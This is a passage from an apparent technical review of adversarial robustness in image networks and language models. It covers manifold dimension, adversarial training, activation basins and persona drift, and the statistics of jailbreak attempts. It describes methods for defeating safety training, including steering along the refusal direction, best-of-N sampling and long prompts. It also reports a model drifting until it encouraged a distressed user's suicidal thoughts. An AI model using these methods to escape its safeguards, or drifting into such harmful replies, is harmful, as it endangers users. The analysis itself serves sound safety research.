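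They then measured how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the result is 10. If one direction has nearly all the variance, it is close to 1.

| Images and network | Dimension of the network's samples | Dimension of natural images |
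|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | About 3,060 of 3,072 | About 10 |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | Over 130,000 of 150,528 | About 20 |
| Room and building scenes, CLIP | Over 135,000 of 150,528 | About 20 |

CLIP is a model that matches images to written descriptions. Its samples for "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same dimension as those for a string of meaningless letters, and both sets looked like noise.

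Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because these sets nearly fill the space, which puts every image close to every category. Their simplified model treats each set as a randomly placed ellipsoid. With 3,072 inputs, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072, compared with 512 between two random images.

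If they are right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds. The team tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and found this pattern. The dimension fell from about 3,060 in the ordinary network to about 250 in the most robust ones, and the manifolds lay farther from random images. For a few categories in the most robust networks, the dimension was roughly 80 to 140, and the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

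However, the trend is a correlation. Robust training changes a network in many ways at once, and nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to have a low-dimensional manifold. The relationship is also loose in places. In one network with 43% robust accuracy, the manifold had between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions, depending on the category. A better test would be to train a network specifically to reduce the manifold's dimension and see whether its robustness improved.

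The sampling method raises a more serious doubt. Even without a network, a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. A very small change to the starting noise is enough to alter an ordinary network's output, so each sample remains almost entirely noise and we would expect a result near 3,060. A robust network requires a larger change, which overwrites more of the noise. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how hard the network is to attack, which would make the correlation less surprising.

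The 90% threshold probably adds to this effect, because the search has to push a robust network well past its usual confidence. Robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often over 95% confident.

Strictly speaking, the manifold has 3,072 dimensions for every one of these networks, because their outputs change continuously. If an image gets 91% confidence, every image close enough to it gets over 90%, whichever way the pixels change. The same is true of people, who would still recognize a photograph of a cat after a tiny change to any pixel. The comparison is also between a figure of 10 for photographs and a figure of 3,060 for altered noise. A network that is 90% sure that noise is a cat clearly classifies images differently from a person, but the comparison makes the difference seem more precisely measured than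 it is.

When the team started the search from photographs of other categories instead of noise, the distances were slightly shorter and the networks ranked in much the same order. This supports the team's account and makes distance from noise a reasonable guide to distance from real images, but it doesn't settle what causes the vulnerability.

### More weights can make robustness possible

A high-dimensional weight space may help with the problems of high-dimensional inputs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many weights a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most the output can change per unit of distance in the input. A network with a small L can't have adversarial examples very close to images it classifies by a wide margin.

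With N training examples in d dimensions, it takes only about N weights to fit the examples somehow. Fitting them smoothly takes about N × d. The proof starts with a single function that has Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, such a function stays close to its average almost everywhere, so the chance that it happens to fit N noisy labels is at most about e^(−Nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For any of them to be likely to fit, p has to be at least about Nd/L², which gives

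L ≥ √(Nd/p)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With the number of weights fixed, sensitivity has to grow as the square root of the input dimension. With the data fixed, a hundred times as many weights allow a network to be ten times smoother.

Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with an earlier experiment on MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. If d is the number of pixels, the law requires 47 million weights. They guessed that the digits effectively vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, which lowers the requirement to between 1 million and 10 million. For ImageNet, similar reasoning gave 10 billion to 100 billion weights. Networks trained for robustness at the time had at most about a billion. They call this comparison highly speculative.

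The law also assumes that the data spread out much as the concentration theorems require, though it allows several separate clusters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that a number of weights proportional to N may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended the law to the error measures that classifiers normally use.

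Even where the law holds, it gives only the minimum number of weights needed, and ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the smoothest function that fits. In the two-spheres experiment, inputs were about as far from the nearest mistake for a network with 29 million weights as for much simpler networks with the same error rate.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training gives the network a reason to choose a smoother function. Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated it as a contest between two searches:

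choose the weights that minimize the average of (the largest error an attacker can cause within the allowed change)

Adversarial training attacks the current network on each training image, then updates the weights to reduce the error on the attacked image. It repeats this with new attacks as the network changes. In CIFAR-10 measurements by Fawzi and colleagues, this made the change needed to fool a network about ten times larger. It also raised the error rate on unaltered photographs from 3.9% to 16.0%, which fits the idea that the network stops using features that are useful but fragile.

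Some results suggest that adversarial training brings a network closer to human vision. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a study in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks with image changes of length up to 30. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. The changes also affected how people classified the images when they saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of length 30 had no effect. Human vision evidently has its own sensitive directions, although it takes a much larger change to mislead a person than an ordinary network.

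Researchers disagreed early on about how well adversarial training could work. In 2018, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would keep odd flaws that a powerful search could find, and that more computing power wouldn't remove them. Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work given enough data and a large enough network. The law of robustness is consistent with his guess that the network must be large, but it doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

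A commenter on the forum post raises a difficulty that more weights wouldn't solve, which is that adversarial training needs a list of allowed changes and a correct label for every altered input. Both are easy to provide for small changes to a photograph, because a slightly altered photo of a cat still shows a cat. It is much harder to predict what an attacker might do to a system with broader abilities, or to label every result. Gilmer and colleagues also note that adversarially trained networks still make mistakes just beyond the distance they trained on.

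Progress on the standard test has been substantial but incomplete. Among the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined, the highest robust accuracy they state exactly is 71%, for a 2023 network, when attackers could change each number in an image by up to 8/255. The true figure may be lower, because RobustBench counts an image as safe if a fixed set of attacks fails, and a stronger attack might succeed. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

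## Does a language model return to its usual behavior after a disturbance?

A language model usually keeps producing coherent text after a small disturbance to its activations. Its usual character is easier to disrupt than its coherence, and some conversations settle into patterns that no developer seems to have intended. Activations and conversations, unlike weights, keep changing after training, so researchers can test whether a behavior is literally an attractor by disturbing the model and checking whether the behavior returns. Many studies that use the word "attractor" don't run this test and show only that similar inputs lead to similar states.

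### Circling an activation

Finlayson and colleagues studied four models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They took the activation for one token of ordinary text and moved it around a circle:

activation at angle θ = r × (cos θ × a + sin θ × u)

Here r is the activation's length, a is its direction and u is a second direction at right angles to a. An angle of 0° gives the original activation, and 90° gives an activation of the same length that points along u. The team passed activations from around the whole circle through one or more layers and measured the output's speed, which is how far it moves per degree of rotation. Where the speed is low, the layers bring neighboring points closer together than they do elsewhere on the circle.

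The speed was low around real activations and peaked about 90° away on either side. The team then drew circles through pairs of activations. Two real activations each sat in a separate slow region with a fast barrier between them, while two artificial activations, generated to match the statistics of real ones, generally shared a single slow region. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 93.8% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model (a measure known as AUROC).

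Finlayson and colleagues call the slow regions attracting basins, but the speeds only show which parts of the circle are slower than others. A disturbance that grew slowly inside a region and quickly outside it would produce the same pattern, even though nothing returned to its starting point.

Their other evidence bears more directly on whether activations return to normal. Real activations get steadily longer as they pass through the layers. Artificial ones inserted partway through often shrank at first, or grew much too fast, and then approached the normal growth rate over later layers. In a few cases the team also mapped artificial activations moving into the basins. This suggests that the layers move strange activations toward regions where real ones lie, though they describe their work as largely exploratory. The evidence doesn't show that a disturbed activation returns to the region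 it came from. A Hopfield network with too many wrong neurons recalls the wrong memory perfectly, and a language model could similarly turn a disturbed activation into one that belongs to a different sentence.

How much of a disturbance gets corrected also depends on how many layers remain. If each layer removed 10% of a disturbance, 3% would be left after 32 layers, but 66% would be left if the disturbance was introduced four layers before the end. Experiments on hardware faults are consistent with this. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits while three language models worked on 13 tasks, and found signs that early layers corrected the resulting errors.

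### Plateaus and features

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that found similar regions with a simpler method. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same phrase ending in "in". They then moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in small steps. The model's output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. In untrained networks the output changed at a nearly constant rate, so the plateaus come from training. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports no such plateaus around artificial activations, even those built from features found in the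 model.

Researchers think each feature, such as whether a text is about a man or a woman, has its own direction in activation space. Models appear to use more features than they have dimensions, so these directions can't all be at right angles to each other. An active feature therefore also produces small activations along many other features' directions. To compute reliably, the layers would have to remove these small activations while passing on the real signals. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that a model that does this should react more to a push along one feature's direction than to a push of the same length spread over several.

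They pushed activations at the second layer of Gemma 2 9B along one direction, along another, and along mixtures of the two. Each time they recorded how large the push had to be before activations near the end of the network changed by a set amount. They then fitted the results to

effect = w₁|c₁|ᵖ + w₂|c₂|ᵖ

where c₁ and c₂ are the push's components along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. Suppose the sensitivities are equal. If p = 2, it makes no difference whether a push goes along one direction or is split between both. If p is larger, an evenly split push has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long to have the same effect.

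| Directions tested in Gemma 2 9B | Average p |
|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 |
| Features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts | 2.28 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The result for matched prompts held in five other models. At p = 2.4, a push split evenly between two features needs to be only 6% longer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true value of p is higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network whose features they knew exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4.

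The effect could be larger for random noise, which spreads over far more than two features. For k equally sensitive directions at right angles, the same formula implies that noise must be k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a push along a single feature to have the same effect. With 4,096 directions, that is twice as long if p = 2.4 and four times as long if p = 3. This would be a benefit of high dimension, but it extrapolates from a formula that the team tested only on pairs of features.

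The team also considers a simpler explanation for plateaus, in which the layers pull activations back toward the region that real activations occupy, without treating features specially. On the feature account, though, error correction can't remove a push along a feature, because the push is indistinguishable from information and the layers have to pass it on. If refusal has its own feature, as work on the refusal direction suggests, error correction would do little to protect it from someone who knows that feature's direction.

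### Layers that undo one another

When researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair (McGrath and colleagues, 2023; Rushing and Nanda, 2024). *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, what a layer added to a token's activation tended to point partly against what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two additions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in size, so chance can't explain this.

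When researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer changed the strength of its correction to match. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it during pre-training.

This pattern isn't necessary for plateaus, since GPT-2 has plateaus without it. The corrections also occur on nearly every token of ordinary text, so they may be a normal part of the computation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In support of this, corrections were most common on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text.

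### Does width make a difference?

None of these studies compared language models that differ only in width, the number of dimensions in each token's activation. Janiak and colleagues came closest. They found sharper jumps between plateaus in larger models, across two families with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Two of the Qwen2 models have 28 layers each but widths of 1,536 and 3,584, so extra layers can't explain the difference between them. However, the wider model also has more than four times as many weights and is better at predicting text, and either could be the reason. Sharper jumps leave the output steadier within a plateau, but they aren't purely a gain in robustness, because a tiny push can change the output completely when an activation lies near the edge.

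Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the number of features in their toy network while keeping its 1,024 neurons. As they increased the features from 4 to 16 times the number of neurons, p rose, so error correction in this network became more selective as features got more crowded. Adding neurons without adding features would relieve the crowding, so it might well make error correction less selective.

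The number of dimensions changes from step to step within a network. Each layer of Qwen2-7B, for example, expands 3,584 numbers to 18,944 and then compresses them again. Huang and colleagues found that hardware errors tended to fade at steps that increase the number of dimensions and grow at steps that reduce it. This may be partly because one wrong number is a smaller share of 18,944 than of 3,584. The errors were random, so the result doesn't show how a network responds to disturbances that someone has chosen.

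### The refusal basin

Finlayson and colleagues also looked for basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They asked it "How do I poison someone?", which it refused to answer, and "Why is the sky blue?", which it answered. At most tokens of either reply, they found two basins, one containing the refusal's activations and the other containing the helpful answer's.

They then asked about the sky again, but moved the activation for the first token of the reply into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations for later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin, even though only the first had been disturbed. This is probably because a model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so a reply that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one. Error correction within the layers can't remove a word the model has already written. The hardware experiments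 fit this explanation, since errors did more damage when they occurred while the model was reading the prompt or choosing its first token.

A refusal to explain why the sky is blue is absurd, but it is fluent and consistent. The layers had kept the text coherent without restoring the right behavior. The same would presumably happen if a disturbance pushed the model toward complying with a harmful request. The maps for the poisoning request showed a second, shallower basin on the side of compliance, and error correction would not make coherent instructions for poisoning someone less stable than a coherent refusal.

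*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measures the range of shifts to a model's internal states that produce a given behavior. The study adds a fixed shift, scores the resulting text, and repeats this across a grid of shifts. Across nine behaviors and 18 models, behaviors with larger regions of successful shifts tended to be stronger (a correlation of 0.68). In OLMo 2 7B, post-training made the regions larger. These stability regions are not basins of attraction, so they don't show that a model returns to a behavior after a disturbance. A large region also doesn't mean that a behavior is desirable, since the behaviors tested included talking like a pirate.

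### Clusters that people call attractors

Two other studies apply the word "attractor" to activations on weaker evidence. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) observed that questions on one subject produce similar activations in the middle layers even if they share few words. In Llama 3.1 8B, "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and a question about Mount Doom had nearly the same activation by layer 24. By comparing new activations with the average for a set of fictional authors, the researchers could block over 90% of questions about those authors while leaving the model's other abilities mostly intact.

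They explain the clusters by proposing that the layers act like one contracting map applied repeatedly, which would pull every starting point toward a fixed point. But they allowed only contracting maps when fitting one to the model's activations, so a good fit shows that contraction is a possible description, not that the layers actually contract. They also didn't disturb an activation to see whether it returned.

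In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) tested whether a written identity works the same way. The identity was a document of about 600 words describing an AI agent's priorities, memory and reasoning style. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases of it and seven documents in the same format describing other agents, then compared the average activations each produced in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 24, the typical distance was 0.0070 between versions of the same identity and 0.0221 between different identities. The pattern also held in Gemma 2 9B.

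The study's controls are good, and they weaken the claim in its title. Paraphrases describing a simpler agent, a financial analyst, clustered almost as tightly as those of the identity document, so most of the effect comes from the documents having the same meaning. The effect also disappeared when Vasilenko used the last token's activation instead of the average over all tokens. The model predicts its next word from that last activation, so this null result counts against the idea that the cluster controls behavior. The only behavioral test used five questions, and the model scored 1.4 out of 5 with no identity document and 2.0 with the full one. Vasilenko claims only that the activations form a cluster and leaves open whether anything pulls them there.

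### Knocking a loop off course

When a model continues its own output, a disturbance can persist in the text, and researchers can keep the model running as long as they like to see whether it fades. Kaplanski had GPT-4o mini continue its own writing for 30 steps, inserted some text partway through, and sorted the results into groups of similar writing. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups 35% of the time, because the model chooses its words partly at random. With about 40 inserted tokens (roughly two sentences), half of the runs ended in a different group from their undisturbed counterpart. Longer insertions raised this to at most 67%, 32 percentage points above the rate from chance alone.

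A different endpoint is weak evidence of a lasting effect, since the two runs might have separated even without the insertion. Kaplanski therefore also counted the runs that changed group right after the insertion and were still displaced at the end. The results depended heavily on how much of the text the software passed to the model.

| Lasting change | Model sees the last 12,000 characters | Model sees everything |
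|---|---|---|
| Left its original group and was outside it at the end | 36% with 400 tokens | About 50% with 400 tokens, 75–80% with 1,500 |
| Was still in the group it first moved to | About 16% with up to 400 tokens | About 50% with 1,500 tokens |

The loop with the shorter memory was harder to displace permanently, mostly because the software had usually deleted the inserted text before the final step. A chatbot with a short memory may recover from a bad influence in the same way, once the text responsible drops out of its memory, but it would lose the effect of a good influence just as quickly.

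The model's tendency to return to its usual behavior was clearer when it had access to the full text. Large insertions of one repeated passage permanently displaced 54% to 58% of runs, compared with 74% to 79% for varied passages of the same length. Kaplanski suggests that the model recovers more easily from repetition. Even so, 1,500 tokens is only two or three pages of text, a modest addition to the input of a system that reads websites and email.

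### Conversations between models

Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, sometimes against a copy of themselves and sometimes against a different model. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for its topic so that only differences in style and approach remained. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies started out similar to those of other pairs but drifted toward an endpoint characteristic of that model. Claude Haiku, for instance, increasingly commented on the conversation itself, while Grok stayed combative.

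To show that the endpoints were distinct, Ko and Geiping calculated

score = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints ÷ average squared distance to the model's own center

The study treats any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But this score is always above 1. The average squared distance between the members of two groups equals the squared distance between their centers plus the spread of both groups, so two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. The better evidence is that the endpoints visibly separate when plotted, that repeated runs ended in similar places, and that the pattern held when the models had no assigned side to argue.

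When two different models were paired, each shifted toward the other. On a scale where 0 is where a model ends when paired with a copy of itself and 1 is where its partner ends when paired with its own copy, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. The models also moved perpendicular to the line between these two endpoints, typically by about 80% of the line's length. Some of that movement is probably ordinary variation between runs, which in 384 dimensions is nearly all perpendicular to the line.

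A partner model that keeps replying disturbs Claude Haiku continuously rather than once. To test whether Claude Haiku's endpoint is an attractor in the strict sense, researchers would have to let another model pull it away from that endpoint, replace the other model with a copy of Claude Haiku, and see whether the conversation drifts back. Ko and Geiping's debates don't include this replacement.

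The best-known example suggests that an attractor needn't resemble the behavior a developer trained. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 report from Anthropic on conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of them, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages consisting mostly of symbols, a state Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". One proposed explanation is that each copy responds to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, the twentieth would be more than six times as warm as the first. A tendency too slight to notice in a single reply could therefore determine where a long conversation ends.

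### Drift from the assistant

Conversations with chatbots can also drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The dimension that accounted for the most variation ran from fantastical characters to roles much like the models' usual helpful persona. They defined an "Assistant axis" as the average activation for the usual persona minus the average for all the other roles.

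Other AI models then posed as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing, but drifted well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

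As the model drifts, its position on the axis seems to follow the user's current message more than its own past position, so the drift doesn't look like a slow slide into another basin. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. If the current message does matter more, changing the subject back to code should restore the Assistant persona, though the team didn't test this. A user who keeps returning to the same painful subject would keep the model away from that persona for as long as the conversation lasts.

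Models that left the Assistant persona still wrote coherently. When the team pushed activations moderately far from the Assistant end, Qwen began to describe itself as a person and invented a birthplace in São Paulo. Only stronger pushes produced strange, mystical prose. The new persona might also be harmless. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all roles, distance from the Assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52), and models close to that end very rarely gave harmful answers.

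Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to the Assistant persona. They propose a stronger tie called activation capping, which changes an activation h at selected layers to

new h = h + v × max(τ − h·v, 0)

where v is the Assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum value. If τ is 5 and the activation's position along the axis is 3, capping raises it to 5. A position of 7 stays as it is. The method adds the restoring force that training failed to supply, and it acts on a single direction in each of 8 layers in Qwen or 16 in Llama.

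Capping cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. It also prevented the worst of Llama's replies to the distressed user. But the role-play jailbreaks had worked 65% to 88% of the time without capping, so a cut of that size would still leave more than a quarter of them working. And if training had given the usual Assistant persona a harmful trait, capping would hold the model to that trait too.

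## Does the number of possible prompts make safety training easier to defeat?

How easily an attacker can defeat a chatbot's safety training depends on the share of prompts that work as jailbreaks and how quickly the attacker can find one. The total number of possible prompts has little to do with it. Attackers can also keep trying, so even if each attempt has a tiny chance of success, the chance that at least one works grows with the number of attempts. Some systems have become much harder to jailbreak, partly because developers put filters and monitors around the model. These can make a system robust even if the model's own tendency to refuse is easy to defeat.

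### Counting prompts

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

different prompts of 20 tokens. Developers can test only a vanishing share of them, so it is tempting to conclude that safety training must leave gaps an attacker can use.

The chance that a random prompt gets a harmful answer depends on the fraction of prompts that work, not on the total number possible. Suppose a model accepts 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts, and one in 10⁵⁰ gets a harmful answer. There are then 10⁵⁰ harmful prompts, but someone trying a billion random prompts a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly have found none. If one in 10,000 of the same number of prompts worked instead, that person would find one almost immediately.

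Attackers don't have to search at random, however. If the effects of the tokens added up, finding the best of all 10¹⁰⁰ prompts would take only about 2 million tests, because there are 20 positions with 100,000 options each. Tokens interact in real models, which makes the search harder, but attackers can still use partial progress to guide it.

Models also differ widely in how many kinds of prompt defeat them. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by two features of their style and used an automated search to find the most harmful answer in each cell. The search found failures in 94% of the cells it reached for Llama 3 8B, 64% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and 0% for GPT-5-Mini. GPT-5-Mini avoided failures only narrowly, because an answer counted as a failure if its harm score exceeded 0.5, and the model's worst answers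 averaged 0.47 and reached exactly 0.50. But the other two models reached the maximum score of 1, and the number of possible prompts can't explain such a difference.

### Trying again

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 1,000 attempts, 63% after 10,000, and almost 100% after 100,000.

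Repeating the same prompt can eventually produce a harmful answer, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. A model that answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries would pass a test of 500 sampled answers about 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often these failures happen with only 500 samples. The method samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration.

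Current systems can fail far more often than this under deliberate attack. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of its own tests, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have even odds of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second.

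### Why the last requests take so long

Earlier studies found that the share of harmful requests still unanswered after k attempts falls roughly as a power law, k⁻ᵇ. The formula for repeated attempts predicts a much faster, exponential fall. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both can be true. Each request can follow the exponential formula while the average falls more slowly, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others.

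Take a request that each attempt has a 50% chance of breaking. After 9 attempts it has a 0.2% chance of still resisting, and after 99 the chance is about 10⁻³⁰. Now take a large set of requests whose chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average share still resisting after k attempts is

average of (1 − p)ᵏ = 1/(k + 1)

which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. The easy requests give way at once, so the average soon depends almost entirely on those with very small p.

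Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Under mild conditions, the reverse also holds. When b is smaller, more requests are very hard. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of requests that have not yet succeeded to a tenth when b = 1, but only to half when b = 0.3.

The team checked this on data from 159 harmful requests put to several leading models of the time. As predicted, the chance that a model would keep refusing a given request fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across requests followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B. Attackers got that model to comply with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests to produce the power law.

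Later work supports the general explanation but questions how well the power law fits. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also derives the long-run rate from the number of requests with very low success rates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that attack success doesn't follow a clean power law, and suggests that the curve seems to turn exponential after many attempts because test sets are small. Any finite test has a hardest request. If each attempt at that request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the curve must become exponential after far more than 10,000 attempts, even if a larger test would have included harder requests.

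A developer can take only partial comfort from attacks being slow on average. An attacker who wants one particular answer faces the p for that request, which may differ from the average, and an attacker who would accept any of several answers can start with the easiest one to get.

### A theorem about long prompts

Instead of making more attempts, an attacker can write a longer prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behavior that training has made rare but not removed. They treat the model's text as a mixture of two sources:

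model = α × badly behaved source + (1 − α) × well-behaved source

Here α is the weight of the bad source before the model has read anything. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the bad source behaves badly on average after every prompt, and that the two sources stay distinguishable. The last assumption means that, for each new sentence in text from the bad source, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the bad source to its probability under the good one is more than β on average. With β = 5, the bad source is about 150 times as likely as the good one to produce a typical sentence in that text.

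Each such sentence in the prompt is evidence that the text comes from the bad source, so the model shifts toward continuing in the same way. This is the same Bayesian reasoning as in the persona selection model, with the prompt supplying the evidence instead of the training data. The theorem guarantees that some prompt brings the model's average behavior within ε of the bad source's level, with a length in sentences of

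(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) ÷ β

If α is one in a billion, ε is 0.1 and β is 5, five sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only about one and a half sentences. The formula doesn't include vocabulary size, so a model that accepted far fewer prompts would be just as vulnerable if those prompts still included the necessary sentences.

The theorem requires more than a nonzero probability of a behavior, though people often summarize it as saying that any such behavior can be drawn out. Suppose a model writes each sentence independently of everything before it, and one sentence in 10,000 is harmful. No prompt can raise that probability. The theorem doesn't apply because this model contains no source that keeps behaving badly over text of any length. Repeated attempts would still eventually produce a harmful sentence.

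Real chatbots respond to context, so the assumptions are plausible for some behaviors. Wolf and colleagues tested them on Llama 2 models, using traits such as agreeableness rather than help with weapons. They couldn't extract a bad source from inside a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used that as a stand-in. For the 13-billion-weight chat model, they predicted a change in behavior after about three sentences and measured one at a similar length. This is fair support for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that every rare behavior has a persistent source.

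Based on their measurements, Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training may partly defeat itself. They estimated that β was about five times as high in the chat model as in the model before safety training. Suppose training cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raises β from 1 to 5. The bad behavior becomes rarer in ordinary use, but the main term in the formula, ln(1/α) ÷ β, falls from about 7 sentences to 4, so the behavior is easier to bring out on purpose.

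Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the theorem extends to models that start with standing safety instructions. The attacker then needs extra text proportional to the instructions' length. In the Llama 2 experiment, a standard set of instructions delayed the change by about one sentence. Such instructions can work much better against attacks that weren't designed to overcome them. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a safety reminder cut the attack success rate from 50% to 10% for Mistral 7B and from 45% to 5% for Llama 3.1 8B, though each figure comes from only 20 prompts.

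In a conversation, the model's own replies also count as evidence. If it starts by refusing, that is evidence for the good source, and the user has to supply more text to outweigh it. *proprietary problems*, a report by the networking company Cisco, compares single prompts with longer conversations for 15 models. In the longer conversations, attack success rose from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, but fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to reinforce its refusal, but it also lets the attacker adapt to each reply, and the second effect seems to be stronger for many models.

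### Do larger models resist better?

Models of different sizes in one family usually share a vocabulary, so comparing them shows what extra weights do when the set of possible prompts stays the same. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Most of its tests involved sorting text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email, because it is then clear when an attack has succeeded.

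Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On movie reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no clear difference. Larger models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests, but these models had been through safety training. Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each example of safety training.

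The paper's experiments with adversarial training support this. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model and added the attacked examples to a pool of training data. Five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, though each round took more computation. They were also more robust when the attack text appeared in a slightly different part of the prompt than in training, but no model of any size was reliably protected when it appeared somewhere very different.

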